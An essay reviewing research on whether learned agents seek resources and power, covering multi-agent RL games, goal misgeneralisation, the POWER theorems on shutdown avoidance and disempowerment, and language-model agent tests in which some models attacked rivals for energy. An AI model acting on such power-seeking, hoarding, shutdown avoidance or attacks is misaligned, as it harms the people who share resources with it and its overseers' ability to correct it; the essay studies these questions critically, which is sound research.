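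Scarcity and patience, which made agents shoot in Gathering, made them farm here. A patient agent short of food learns to invest in whatever the environment allows, and whether that investment harms anyone depends largely on the available actions. Larger groups of farmers had trouble with cheaters that lived off crops others had tended, until the researchers let successful behaviour spread through social learning.

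In *Spatial Pattern Formation from Multi-Agent Learning in Public Goods Dilemmas* (2026), agents that contribute to a common good learned to move from poor patches towards richer neighbouring ones with probability 0.71, and away from them with probability 0.08. When the researchers removed this preference from the learned rules, the agents no longer clustered. Clustering was also weaker when free-riding agents learned at the same time. The contributing agents seek the resource but don't keep others from it. In a harvesting game in *In Trust We Survive* (2026), although each agent earns points only for its own harvest, a learning rule based on trust led to fewer clashes than the same set-up without it, over 30 runs. So the amount of conflict depends on the learning rule as well as on the rules of the game.

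### Sharing without weapons

In *Emergent Resource Exchange and Tolerated Theft Behavior using Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Garbus and Pollack (2023) trained four agents with PPO, which OpenAI also used for hide-and-seek. Fruit grows on one side of the map and greens on the other. Agents eat a little of what they carry at every step, earning 1 point if they have both foods and 0.1 if they have only one. They also earn points for gathering newly grown food. At night, an agent loses up to 10 points a step unless it stands near a campfire in the middle of the map. Agents can move, pick food up and put it down, but they can't attack or steal from one another's stores.

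The agents gathered one kind of food by day and waited out the night by the fire for tens of thousands of training rounds before they learned to trade. In four of the five main runs they formed two pairs. Each partner put down half a unit of food, then the two swapped places and picked up what the other had left. Half a unit lasts five steps, so a trade was worth about 4.5 extra points to each. When the researchers took control of one partner and tried to cheat, the other always took its food back. Outsiders were more successful, intercepting food from seven of the eight pairs.

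In the fifth run, two agents shared a fruit patch, so three agents were trading and one of them had no partner. The agent with greens learned to drop some of them to draw this spare agent away, then traded undisturbed with the remaining one. When the researchers prevented it from dropping greens, the spare agent stood in the way and disrupted the trade. Garbus and Pollack compare the dropped greens to *tolerated theft*, an anthropological hypothesis that animals and people let others take food when it is not worth defending. The spare agent had no weapon, but it got a share because it could block the trading spot with its body. The designers had not provided for this mild form of resource control.

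Agents with more food than they could eat sometimes dropped the surplus. They gained nothing by keeping it, so this was indifference rather than generosity, but it does not support the idea that agents hoard by default.

Sharing depended on the environment as much as fighting did. With a night penalty of 3 instead of 10, agents stayed out to gather both foods themselves and traded less. With no penalty, they did not swap even when they passed close by one another carrying complementary foods. Anyone who discounts ramp locking as an artifact of the lock must also discount trade as an artifact of the campfire.

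### The games compared

In the games below, agents learned lasting exclusion when others wanted the same resource and keeping them out took little effort. The comparison has a gap in its possession column because the contested resource gives points directly in every shared-resource game. Agents in these games therefore learned to control what they already valued. The evidence that agents learn to value something that gives no points still comes mainly from hide-and-seek and parts of XLand. The games are also a biased sample, since their designers mostly set out to study conflict and cooperation and chose rules that allowed both. The second row of the table covers the hide-and-seek variant in which hiders had to protect food.

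| Game | Rivalry | Means of exclusion | Reward for possession | Behaviour learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hide-and-seek | Zero-sum between teams | Locks that last all game | None | Hiders build shelters and lock ramps away |
| Hide-and-seek, food protection | Zero-sum over food | Boxes, and seekers frozen at the start | Seekers score for food and hiders lose as much | Hiders wall in the seekers and leave the food open |
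| XLand | Depends on the goals | Freezing for 5 seconds, removal for 3, pushing | Under some goals | Agents tag players that hold objects relevant to their own goal |
| Gathering | Two agents, same apples | Beam, temporary removal | A point per apple | Frequent removal if apples are scarce or removal is long |
| Commons game, all armed, open map | Same apples, which can run out | Beam, 25-step removal | A point per apple | Collapse, then widespread shooting and recovery |
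| Commons game, one of twelve armed | Same | Beam for one agent only | A point per apple | The armed agent holds a territory and harvests it sustainably |
| Commons game, single-entrance regions | Same | Beam and a narrow doorway | A point per apple | The first agent to learn exclusion takes most of the reward |
| Commons Harvest, 2 to 7 agents | Same | Beam | A point per apple | Up to four agents sustain the supply, five or more exhaust it |
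| Territory | Players compete for walls | Beam, permanent removal | Yes, for each wall held | Invasion by agents trained among attackers, tolerance by others |
| Farming world | Shared crops | No action that removes a rival | Points for eating | Cultivation if wild food is scarce, cheating in larger groups |
| Trading Game | Shared food patches | Standing in the way | Points for gathering and eating | Exchange in pairs, and tolerated theft in one of five runs |

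## Do agents keep collecting when collecting no longer helps?

In the apple games, every apple scores a point, so an agent always has a reason to keep collecting. To find out whether an agent also collects out of habit, researchers need a resource that stops being useful. They train an agent in a world where the resource is scarce and helps it score, then move it, without further training, to a world with more of the resource than it can use.

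In the experiments below, an agent learns alone, so if it keeps collecting when collecting no longer helps, competition for the resource can't be the reason.

### Keys with nothing to open

The key-collecting agents that Ngo and colleagues cite come from *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Koch, Langosco and colleagues, 2021). Each chest takes one key, and the agents earn reward only for opening chests. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, and the test mazes had twice as many keys as chests.

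In the test mazes, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half of the keys had no chest to open. Occasionally it tried to collect the keys already in its inventory, which the game displays in the top right corner of the screen, and it spent the rest of the game doing this instead of opening the remaining chests.

Koch and colleagues report a much lower average reward in the test mazes than in training, but they don't report how many surplus keys the agent collected. The drop in reward is a rough measure of surplus collecting, because the reward can't exceed the number of keys or chests, whichever is smaller, and that limit may differ between the two kinds of maze. The main evidence is their description of what the agent did.

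This kind of failure is now called *goal misgeneralisation*. The agent stays competent in a new situation but behaves as if it were pursuing a different goal from the one its reward specified. This agent found its way around the new mazes and used that skill to fetch keys, whereas one that kept hitting walls would have failed to generalise at all. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) adds the condition that the agent must be able to do the intended task in the new situation, if necessary after a little extra tuning. Both papers define a goal by behaviour, so calling key collection the agent's goal doesn't imply that the network represents a goal anywhere.

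### Why the reward can't separate the two rules

Suppose that in a simplified maze, plentiful objects are 3 steps apart and rare ones 10 steps apart, and the game ends after 50 steps. Compare two rules an agent might learn:

- *Every key*: collect all the keys, then open chests.
- *Enough keys*: collect keys until there is one for each unopened chest, then open chests.

| Maze | Rule | Keys collected | Chests opened at steps | Score |
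|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training: 3 keys, 10 chests | Every key | 3 | 33, 36, 39 | 3 |
| Training: 3 keys, 10 chests | Enough keys | 3 | 33, 36, 39 | 3 |
| Test: 10 keys, 3 chests | Every key | 10 | 40, 50 | 2 |
| Test: 10 keys, 3 chests | Enough keys | 3 | 19, 29, 39 | 3 |

In training, the agent runs out of keys long before it has one for each chest, so "collect every key" and "collect one key per chest" choose the same action at every step. Both rules earn the same reward, so more training doesn't favour either. The agent's behaviour in the test mazes then depends on which rule a network learns more easily. Collecting every key is presumably easier to learn because it needs no counting. Koch and colleagues suggest it is also because agents pick up keys more often than they earn reward, while the two still go together in training.

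Collecting surplus keys also reduces the agent's return substantially only when time runs short. If the game lasted 60 steps, the key collector would still open all three chests, only later. With the discount factor of 0.999 that Koch and colleagues used, the delay would reduce its return by about 2%. Even a training set with some surplus keys might therefore correct the habit slowly.

### Shields after the monsters are gone

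Shah and colleagues created a similar situation by changing only the length of the game. Their agent moves on a 14-by-14 grid with five apples, five shields and five monsters that chase it. It gets +1 for an apple, −1 for colliding with a monster and nothing for a shield. If it is carrying a shield when a monster reaches it, the shield and the monster are destroyed and the agent loses no reward. The best policy is to concentrate on shields while there are monsters and on apples afterwards.

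The researchers trained agents on games of 25, 100 or 200 steps and tested them all on games of 200. Monsters are almost always present in the first 25 steps, so agents trained on 25-step games almost always had a use for shields. In longer games, trained agents often destroy all the monsters. When that happened, the agents trained on 25 steps kept collecting shields and ate fewer apples than agents trained on 200. The averages come from eight training runs per game length, with 100 test games for each.

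These agents collected more shields than the agents trained on long games, but they didn't favour shields over apples as consistently as an agent with a fixed preference would have. The extra shields could also have been insurance, since an agent that has rarely experienced a world without monsters has no evidence that they won't return. That explanation doesn't work for surplus keys, because no new chests appear during a game.

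The agent's own success made the shields useless. A resource can therefore lose its purpose without anyone redesigning the environment, and designers who test only short games would not notice this.

### Cutting down every tree

In another of Shah and colleagues' experiments, an agent earns a point for each tree it chops on a 10-by-10 grid. The grid holds at most ten trees, and the chance that a new one appears at each step depends on the number n still standing:

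r = max(0.000001, 0.3 × log(1 + n) / log 11)

The chance that a new tree appears is about 22% per step with five trees left, about 9% with one left, and one in a million on a bare grid. The agent learns continuously, and the grid never resets.

At first the agent chopped clumsily, and any improvement raised its reward. It then became good enough to clear nearly all the trees in most of the 256 copies of the grid it was training on, and its reward stayed close to zero for a long time. Eventually it learned to leave the last few trees alone, the trees recovered, and it settled on chopping readily only when seven or more were standing. With the minimum regrowth rate set to zero, the agent destroyed the trees permanently.

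The tree-chopping example is weaker evidence of a habit than the keys or the shields. Each tree still earned a point when trees were scarce, so they were still worth collecting. But chopping them quickly reduced later reward, an effect the agent had not experienced early in training. Shah and colleagues count this as goal misgeneralisation because "chop as fast as possible" and "chop sustainably" both fitted the agent's experience up to that point, though one could equally say that it hadn't finished learning.

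The result is still relevant to the commons games, where groups of agents stripped the map of apples. In Perolat and colleagues' study, a lone agent learned not to exhaust its supply, but it started each game with a fresh map. An agent with no rivals can ruin a resource if it has to learn on a map that never resets, so when a group exhausts a resource, that is not by itself a sign of competition.

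### What more varied training achieves

If agents keep collecting because their training lacked situations where collecting doesn't help, adding those situations should remove the habit, and for shields it did. Agents trained on 100-step games experienced a world without monsters and behaved almost identically to those trained on 200-step games. Once the monsters were gone, both picked up shields at about the rate of an agent moving at random.

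Koch and colleagues tested this remedy on a different game, in which an agent had learned to run to the right end of a level because the rewarding coin was always there. When they moved the coin to a random place in a few percent of the training levels, the agent ignored it much less often. They didn't run the equivalent test with keys.

Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues rebuilt the keys-and-chests game for *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025), with 3 keys and 10 chests in ordinary mazes and 10 keys and 3 chests in surplus mazes. They varied the share of surplus mazes in training from one in 100,000 to one in ten, and trained each agent for 400 million steps, twice as many as in the original experiment. They also recorded the average number of keys the agent carried, which measures hoarding more directly than reward does. When the agents scored badly in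 surplus mazes, they were carrying more keys.

When training mazes were selected at random, the agents kept collecting too many keys unless about 10% of the mazes had surplus keys. In a simpler game about finding cheese, making 1% of the mazes corrective was enough. So a few counterexamples may not stop agents from over-collecting.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues also prove a result that helps explain this. If rewards are scaled so that an agent's return in any maze lies between 0 and 1, and surplus mazes make up a share α of training, an agent that fails completely in all the surplus mazes loses at most α on average. Training never finds the exact optimum. If it stops within ε of the best possible average return, and ε is at least α, a policy that pursues the wrong goal can still count as good enough. The theorem shows that such a policy is possible, but training may not find it.

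Their remedy is to select mazes by *regret*, which is how far the agent falls short of the best possible return in a maze:

G(π; θ) = max V(π′; θ) − V(π; θ)

Here V is the expected return, π is the agent's policy, θ is the maze, and the maximum is over all policies π′. In the simplified example above, ignoring discounting, the "every key" rule has a regret of 0 in the training maze and 3 − 2 = 1 in the test maze. A selector that favours high-regret mazes would therefore keep giving the agent mazes with surplus keys for as long as the agent over-collected. In theory, an agent that has minimised its worst-case regret does nearly as well as possible in every maze the selector can choose.

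The method depends on knowing the best possible return. When the team computed it exactly, the strongest version of the method prevented the habit at every share of surplus mazes they tried, down to one in 100,000. The exact value is rarely available, so they also tried estimating it as the highest return the agent had ever achieved in that maze. With this estimate, the same version did worse than ordinary random selection. Surplus mazes contain few chests, so the agent seldom scores well in them by chance, and its best past score is a poor estimate of the best possible return. If the collector in the example had never opened more than two chests, its estimated regret would be zero.

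All the methods in the study also require designers to generate the right situations and reward the right behaviour in them. That is easy when there are surplus keys, but Shah and colleagues think the main difficulty is anticipating every relevant kind of variety before deploying an agent.

### A habit about keys, or about resources?

The experiments support part of the mechanism that Ngo and colleagues propose. Agents learned to pursue something that had only been a means to reward, and they kept pursuing it after it stopped leading to reward. This is evidence for the convergence reading and against the expectation that agents lose interest in a resource once it is no longer useful.

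The agents learned to collect keys or shields, though, and neither experiment tested whether they would also collect other useful objects. Another of Koch and colleagues' experiments suggests that they might not. An agent trained to reach a yellow gem had to choose between a yellow star and a red gem, and it consistently went to the star. Its learned goal carried over to things of the same colour. The agent that tried to collect the pictures of keys in its inventory similarly went for something that looked like a key but had no use. Under convergent acquisition, agents would pursue useful objects whatever they looked like. These collecting habits seem as closely tied to their games as the hide-and-seek agents' building skills were.

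There is also evidence that agents act from habit rather than calculation. Koch and colleagues let the agent pass through the wall at the end of a level in the coin game. The agent's critic, the network that estimates future reward, gave the highest value to standing just in front of the wall. If the agent had chosen its actions by those estimates, it would have stopped there, but it ran through the wall all 114 times it reached it.

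The repaired agents are harder to classify. An agent that stops collecting shields when the monsters are gone may have learned that shields are then useless, or it may have learned to collect them only when a monster is in view. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested their agents on new mazes with 10 keys and 3 chests, the same numbers as in the corrective training mazes. An agent could do well there by looking for chests whenever a maze has many keys. Mazes with six keys and five chests, for example, would better test whether it compares the two numbers.

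These studies also don't show how common such habits are. Shah and colleagues say they deliberately designed many of their examples to display the failure. The 10% figure would worry someone who thinks AI systems will mostly train on tasks where more money or computing power always helps, since such training would include few situations where a surplus is useless. But the figure comes from one small maze game, and agents with broader training may adjust more easily, as the XLand agents did when their goal changed mid-game.

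If researchers repeated the maze experiment with several competing agents, taking every key could be a sensible way to stop rivals from opening chests, so continued collecting would no longer be evidence of a habit. To check for one, they would have to train the agents together and then test each one alone, with more keys than it could use.

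## What the mathematics of power-seeking predicts for trained agents

Each experiment so far tested a limited set of goals in designed worlds. The instrumental convergence thesis covers almost any goal, and nobody can train agents on all of them. A proof can cover them together, but it needs exact definitions of "power" and "most goals". *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) defined both for reinforcement learning.

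### How POWER is defined

Their measure, written in capitals as POWER, starts from the idea that power is the ability to achieve a range of goals. Suppose an agent is in some state, and someone then gives it a randomly drawn goal, which it pursues perfectly. POWER is the reward per step it can expect, on average over the goals:

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

- s is the state, for instance the position of the agent and of every object.
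- γ is the discount factor.
- R is a reward function, which gives every state a number. R(s) is the reward for being in s itself.
- V*(s, γ) is the discounted return from s onwards under the best possible policy for R.
- E is the average over reward functions drawn from a chosen distribution.

Turner and colleagues subtract R(s) because the agent is already in s and can't change that reward. The weights on future steps, γ + γ² + γ³ and so on, add up to γ/(1 − γ), so multiplying by the inverse, (1 − γ)/γ, converts the total into reward per step.

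Suppose a corridor leads to one room and a hall leads to three. An agent that enters a room stays there and collects that room's reward at every step. The rewards are independent, and every value between 0 and 1 is equally likely. An agent in the corridor can reach only one room, whose reward averages 1/2, so the corridor's POWER is 1/2. An agent in the hall can pick the best of three rooms. The chance that all three rewards fall below some value x is x³, so the best of them averages 1 − 1/4 = 3/4, which is the hall's POWER.

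With n rooms the figure is n/(n + 1). The second room adds 1/6, the third adds 1/12, and the 101st adds less than a ten-thousandth. So even an agent that valued POWER for its own sake would have little reason to accumulate many options here. This depends on rewards being capped at 1, since rare, very large rewards would make extra options worth more.

If an agent at the fork between the corridor and the hall is patient enough, its best choice depends only on which of the four rooms gives the most reward. Each room is equally likely to be the best, and the hall leads to three of them, so the hall is the right choice for three goals out of four. If the agent's discount factor is near 0, its choice depends only on whether the corridor or the hall itself gives more reward, so it chooses each for half of the goals.

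### What the theorems prove

Uniform rewards are an arbitrary choice, and Turner and colleagues avoid relying on them by counting permutations. They start with any reward function and consider the different ways to assign its rewards to the states. If the rewards in the four rooms are 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0.1, there are 24 ways to assign them. Six put the 0.9 at the end of the corridor and 18 put it off the hall. The proportion is the same for any four numbers with a single largest one.

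In the theorems, "most" means something weaker than three out of four. An action tends to be optimal if at least as many permutations favour it as favour the alternative. The proof pairs each reward function that favours the corridor with one that favours the hall, by swapping the rewards of the corridor's room and one of the hall's rooms. No two corridor-favouring functions are paired with the same function, so they can't outnumber the hall-favouring ones. The proof applies only if the larger set of futures contains a copy of the smaller one, after some relabelling of the states.

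That symmetry is hard to satisfy exactly, so the paper's main theorem covers agents that maximise average reward over unlimited time. For these agents, only the states they can end up in matter, and the theorem compares sets of those states. Shutdown leads to no other state, so most reward functions make it optimal to avoid shutdown when the agent could end up in several other states. In Turner and colleagues' Pac-Man example, the ghosts stay but the scoring changes, and most scoring rules still favour avoiding immediate death.

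This isn't true by definition, because seeking POWER can be a detour. In one of the paper's examples, an agent can go to a place that leads to three end states or to one that leads to only two. With uniformly distributed rewards, the first place has a POWER of 3/4 and the second 2/3, but heading for the first is optimal for only a third of reward functions.

The theorems cover staying alive and keeping options open, but not gathering resources. Turner and colleagues conjecture that far-sighted optimal policies tend to accumulate resources "to the detriment of any other agents in the environment", but say they don't yet formally understand if, when or why POWER-seeking policies disempower others.

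### How far this reaches the case studies

| | The theorems | Hide-and-seek | XLand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goals | All permutations of a reward function | One score and its negation | Many goals, built from 212 conditions |
| Policy | Optimal | Learned and imperfect | Learned and imperfect |
| What the agent observes | The complete state | What is in view, plus distance readings | A camera image and its own goal |
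| Other agents | Part of a fixed environment | Learning at the same time | A changing pool of co-players |

Turner and colleagues hold the environment fixed and vary the goal, whereas Baker and colleagues mostly held the goal fixed and varied the environment. The theorems don't determine whether hide-and-seek is one of the many goals that favour control of the boxes or one of the exceptions, because they only establish what holds for most permutations of a reward function.

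Those permutations are also unlike the goals designers write. A complete state of hide-and-seek records the position of everything in the arena, so shuffling the rewards might give a point for one arrangement and nothing for an almost identical one with a ramp turned by a degree. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that some permutations may be more likely than others in practice.

POWER also depends on how finely one describes the world. If every action leads to a different state and no state ever recurs, the possible futures form a tree with the same number of branches everywhere. With independent rewards, every state in that tree has the same POWER, whether the agent holds a key or has lost it. A simulator with continuous positions and a running clock is closer to such a tree than to the corridor and the hall. For resources to be valuable in this sense, someone must group states into outcomes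 that could matter for a goal, and the choice of grouping affects the result.

XLand is closer to the theorems' setting because its goals vary widely. But its designers built every goal from relations between players, objects and floors, so objects are useful more often than they would be if rewards were shuffled at random.

The gap between learned and optimal policies also affects what counts as an option. Turner and colleagues give the example of a lottery. Some policy buys the winning ticket, but it would be odd to say that a buyer therefore has the power to win. They suggest measuring POWER by the policies an agent could actually find. In another example, an agent has five possible end states, two of which each require one particular action out of an astronomical number. With uniform rewards, the agent's POWER is 1/2 while it acts at random, 3/4 once it can find three of the states, and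 5/6 if it can find all five. The value of a ramp in hide-and-seek likewise depended on what the seekers had learned to do with it.

### Extensions to agents that aren't optimal

Turner and Prasad Tadepalli extended the results in 2022, replacing the assumption of optimality with *retargetability*. Turner's dissertation, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, includes this work. A decision procedure is retargetable if changing its settings, such as what the designers reward, can redirect it from one outcome to another. Suppose an agent can reach more outcomes by gaining power than without it. If changing the settings can steer the procedure to any of them, most settings produce power-seeking, even if the procedure is far from optimal. The proportion of settings that do so grows with the amount of power at stake.

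Training by reinforcement is retargetable to some degree. When hiders were rewarded for eating, they moved their fort to the food, though not when the food was spread too widely. Designers can't redirect a learner to an outcome it never discovers, and weak learners miss outcomes that take a long chain of steps, as control of resources often does. To apply the theorem to hide-and-seek, one would have to show that training can reach outcomes both with and without control of objects, and that those with control are more numerous, which a few variants of the game don't show.

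Many goals can be consistent with the rewards an agent received in training, and Krakovna and Kramar assume that the agent has learned one of them. They then consider a new situation in which the agent can either accept shutdown or avoid it, and prove that under their assumptions it is likely to avoid it. Training alone doesn't rule out the goals that favour survival, because the agent never faced that choice during training.

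The keys-and-chests mazes fit the first part of this well, since training there couldn't distinguish between two goals. The assumption that an agent then acts on its learned goal is harder to accept for such simple agents. The agent in the coin game ran through the wall although its own value estimates favoured stopping. The closest case study to shutdown is Gathering, where agents learned to dodge the beam that would remove them. But removal had meant fewer apples throughout training, so their dodging doesn't test a prediction about a new situation.

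### Two agents with unrelated goals

Turner and colleagues define POWER for one agent in a fixed world. Extending it to two agents is awkward because each agent's best policy depends on the other's, and there may be several stable combinations. Harris and simonsdsuo (2022) avoid this problem in *Instrumental convergence* by training the agents in turn. Agent H, which stands for a human, learns the best policy for each of many reward functions while the other agent moves at random. H's policies are then frozen, and Agent A, which stands for a much faster-learning AI, is trained against them. Each agent's POWER in a state is its average return from that state over many pairs of reward functions.

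They can also control how alike the two goals are. To get a correlation of, say, 0.3, they give both agents the same reward function 30% of the time and draw two independent ones otherwise. When the goals had a correlation of 1, the agents' POWERs matched exactly in every state of a 3-by-3 grid. With uncorrelated goals, the POWERs had a correlation of about −0.5, so positions that were good for one agent tended to be bad for the other. For example, H had less POWER when A stood in the centre, where A had the most options. Harris and simonsdsuo call this *instrumental misalignment-by-default*. The POWERs stopped being negatively correlated once the goals had a correlation of about 0.2, although that figure depends on how the experimenters mixed the reward functions.

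They repeated the experiment with unrelated goals in a maze of 31 cells, first letting the agents pass through each other and then forbidding them to share a cell.

| Discount factor | Can the agents share a cell? | Correlation between their POWERs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Yes | −0.54 |
| 0.1 | No | −0.45 |
| 0.99 | Yes | −0.32 |
| 0.99 | No | −0.45 |

Forbidding overlap reduced the conflict between short-sighted agents, because each lost options when the other stood next to it and both did better apart, but it increased the conflict between far-sighted agents. A had its highest POWER where it could shut H into a dead-end corridor, and H's POWER was low in that corridor. Of the mathematical results, this comes closest to the resource control that trained agents showed, and it resembles the hiders who walled the seekers into a corner. According to Harris and simonsdsuo, the value of blocking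 appeared fairly abruptly as the discount factor rose above about 0.9.

The negative correlation shows that the agents would value the same situations differently, not that they actually fought. It also depends on how "unrelated goals" is defined. Each reward function assigns a number to every *pair* of positions, so H's reward depends on where A is standing even when neither can get in the other's way. If each agent's reward depended only on its own cell and the agents could pass through each other, neither could affect the other's return and the correlation would be exactly zero. The result therefore shows that conflict can arise between agents whose goals are independent but concern the same things. The goals of people and AI systems in a shared world may well overlap in this way, but the experiment's design assumes that overlap.

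The set-up also makes A dominant. H never learns to respond to A, whereas hiders and seekers keep adapting to each other. Harris and simonsdsuo describe their evidence as anecdotal examples rather than a systematic investigation, and report only a few of the hundreds of experiments they ran. They suggest trying sparser rewards and more realistic physical interactions.

### Power without a complete ranking

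Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, objects that the earlier theorems assume too much about goals and environments to support a claim about agents in general. He mentions a 2016 model by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares that does include resources, but its agent distributes them among separate regions under fixed rules for how they grow.

Tarsney starts instead from a tree of choices and chance events that ends in outcomes. He assumes that the agent maximises expected utility and that an observer knows almost nothing about its goals. The observer treats all outcomes alike, rules out no pattern of preferences and assumes only that the agent isn't indifferent to everything. The agent has more power in one situation than in another if it can bring about a wider range of probability distributions over outcomes.

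If one situation offers everything that another does and something more, such an agent is more likely than not to choose it. If it offers improvements in every direction, as extra money or computing power might, the agent is practically certain to choose it. These results are elementary, and the philosopher Dmitri Gallow objected to a similar definition on the grounds that such claims are too easy to be interesting. Tarsney replies partly that the results also tell us about trade-offs, since an agent that stands to gain in every direction will accept some small risk of a bad outcome to do so.

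Real choices usually open some possibilities and close others, and Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of options by power can predict every such choice. Suppose there are four outcomes. One option lets the agent rule out any one outcome and leaves the other three equally likely. The other lets it raise the probability of any one outcome to 1/2 and leaves the rest at 1/6 each.

| Agent | Rule out one outcome | Raise one outcome |
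|---|---|---|
| Dislikes one outcome and is happy with the other three | 1 | 5/6 |
| Likes one outcome and is unhappy with the other three | 1/3 | 1/2 |

The numbers are expected utilities, with 1 for a liked outcome and 0 for a disliked one. The first agent prefers to rule out an outcome, and the second prefers to raise the chance of its favourite. Neither option gives more power in a sense that would let us predict the choice without knowing which kind of agent is choosing.

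A hider that locks a ramp to keep seekers from climbing in resembles the agent that tries to avoid one outcome. An agent collecting apples differs because it gains from each one it picks. Both control resources, but evidence of one kind of control is not evidence of the other.

Tarsney thinks the thesis predicts more for agents with a realistic chance of absolute or nearly absolute power, the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. Such power serves almost any goal better than most alternatives do. He thinks the thesis may predict relatively little in a world of many competing agents, where seeking power has drawbacks and closes off other options. The only armed agent among Perolat's twelve was closer to absolute power than any hider, but it still kept to one corner of the map.

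He leaves open how far one agent's power comes at another's expense. In his example, a group is ordering pizza and everyone would go along with whatever anyone else suggested, so each person has complete power over the toppings without reducing anyone else's. Power comes at others' expense when agents want different things and won't defer to each other. Hide-and-seek is designed to be the extreme case, since hiders and seekers have opposing goals.

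### From the theorems to the argument about risk

In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) argues that the theorems leave most of the argument for catastrophic risk unsupported. He had already challenged that argument's appeal to instrumental convergence in *What power seeking theorems do not show*. An agent may not pursue power even when it would help with a goal, or may pursue it without going to extremes. For example, money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he has other values. The risk argument requires that agents be likely to seek power to the point of permanently disempowering humanity, and he makes three objections to using the theorems to support that claim.

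First, the theorems mostly concern avoiding shutdown. A tendency to avoid shutdown would explain why people couldn't easily stop an agent that was already trying to disempower them, but not why the agent would try. Turner and colleagues use their conjecture about resources to explain that, but Thorstad doubts that keeping options open would lead an agent to disempower people. He cites Gallow's point that disempowering humans might reduce an agent's options by leaving it fewer other agents to interact with.

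His second objection is that the counting argument can also predict harmless behaviour. Suppose the shutdown state is replaced with *Dreamland*, a large network of harmless states that the agent can move between but never leave, such as different ways of counting sheep. In the earlier example, if a third exit led to 96 such states, the highest-reward state would be among them in 96% of the permutations, so most goals would favour entering Dreamland. If that prediction is sound, designers have an easy way to make agents harmless. If it fails because a sensible agent would treat all the sheep-counting states as much the same, then counting states was never a reliable way to predict what agents want.

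This is probably the most damaging of the three for the theorems as they stand. A defender could reply that only outcomes that matter to an agent's goal should count as options. But applying that rule requires knowing something about the goal, and the theorems were appealing because they seemed to work without that knowledge.

Thorstad also objects that permuted goals may not be goals the agent could easily have had. For example, he values helping an old lady across the street and abhors robbing her. He would be a robber if those two values were swapped, but nothing about his upbringing made that likely. Adding blackmail and murder to the list of possible crimes increases the number of permutations that favour crime without making him more likely to commit one. Similarly, an agent's goals depend on its training, which the original theorems leave out.

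Turner and colleagues grant that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, but think it may be hard to find one that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking. Retargetability offers a better answer to the objection that real agents' goals aren't drawn at random, because it concerns settings that a training process could actually receive. Experiments could then measure how many of those settings lead to resource control. Tarsney concedes that he hasn't shown that real AI systems will have anything like randomly drawn goals, but adds that a 50/50 chance of power-seeking in the first superintelligent agent would be more than enough to worry about.

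Thorstad also discounts the evidence from simple learners. The agent that kept collecting keys knew only its mazes, whereas a language model has learned from text on nearly every subject. When he put the key-hoarding strategy to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, it rejected the idea as counterproductive. It also refused, on moral grounds, to infect people with tumours to speed up a cure for cancer. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* counters this kind of reassurance by arguing that a system may know what people want and still not do it. GPT-4o's answers are evidence of what it knows, but they don't show how an agent built on such a model would behave while carrying out a task.

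## Resource-seeking tests on language-model agents

To study how language models treat resources while they work, researchers have given them a task and a supply that others also want or own.

Results from language-model agents are harder to interpret than those from hide-and-seek. OpenAI's hiders started with random numbers in their network, so whatever they did with a ramp must have come from training on the score. Developers first train a language model to predict text written by people, then to follow instructions, and often to solve problems for reward. A model that takes another agent's supplies may be imitating stories in which people do that, interpreting the prompt as a request to do it, or taking them because it has worked out that they will help it finish its job. The instrumental convergence thesis concerns only the last explanation, but the act looks the same in all three cases.

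Training on large amounts of text could make resource-seeking more or less likely. Thorstad argues that broad experience limits the ways a system's goals can go wrong, much as it does in people. Masumori and Ikegami (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, argue that human writing contains a lot of reasoning about survival and that models learn it.

### Power in text games

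An early comparison of the two kinds of agent used MACHIAVELLI, a benchmark of 134 text games that Alexander Pan and colleagues published in 2023. The player reads a scene and picks from a list of actions. The benchmark measures power as the sum of physical energy, money, influence on characters' well-being and social influence over all the scenes in a game.

Mujtaba, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Machiavellian Agents*, repeated the comparison on ten of the games. They trained one agent by reinforcement learning to maximise points in each game. The small language model LLaMA 2 7B played without any training on the games. The power scores below are relative to a player that picks actions at random.

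| Player | Game points | Power | Money alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 12.0 | 100 | 100 |
| Reward-trained agent | 29.7 | 164 | 151 |
| Reward-trained agent, penalised for actions predicted to be harmful | 27.7 | 106 | 113 |
| Language model | 12.8 | 101 | 103 |

The language model scored hardly more points than random choice, so its low power score is little evidence of what a competent player would do. (Pan and colleagues had used the stronger GPT-4.) The penalised agent is more informative. It kept 93% of the reward-trained agent's points and lost most of the extra power, so the reward-trained agent had gained much more power than it needed to score well.

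The agent sought power more, but it also did more of nearly everything else the benchmark records, including trespassing, killing and spying. The benchmark adds up scores over a whole game, so an agent that played longer would score higher on all of these. The increase in power-seeking could therefore reflect longer games rather than a learned tendency to seek power for its own sake.

### Simulated worlds with scarce energy

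Masumori and Ikegami put language models in a world based on Sugarscape, a 1996 simulation of simple agents competing for food. Agents live on a 30-by-30 grid, where moving uses 2 units of energy and staying put uses 1. A food source gives 50 units, and an agent with no energy left dies. Agents can also share energy, reproduce or attack. The prompt does not tell them to survive or pursue any other goal.

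In the harshest test, two agents stood side by side with 20 units of energy each and no food anywhere. GPT-4o attacked the other agent in 83% of trials, and Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash did so in 50%. The other five models never attacked, and one, Claude 3.5 Haiku, shared its energy in 83% of trials. Masumori and Ikegami call this evidence of "genuine survival instincts" in some models.

The evidence is weaker than these percentages suggest. The paper doesn't give the number of trials, but every rate is a multiple of one-sixth and the reported spreads fit six trials per model, so 83% probably means five out of six. The prompt also tells agents that they can attack and kill others "to get their energy", so the models didn't have to discover what attacking was good for, whereas the hiders had to discover this about locks.

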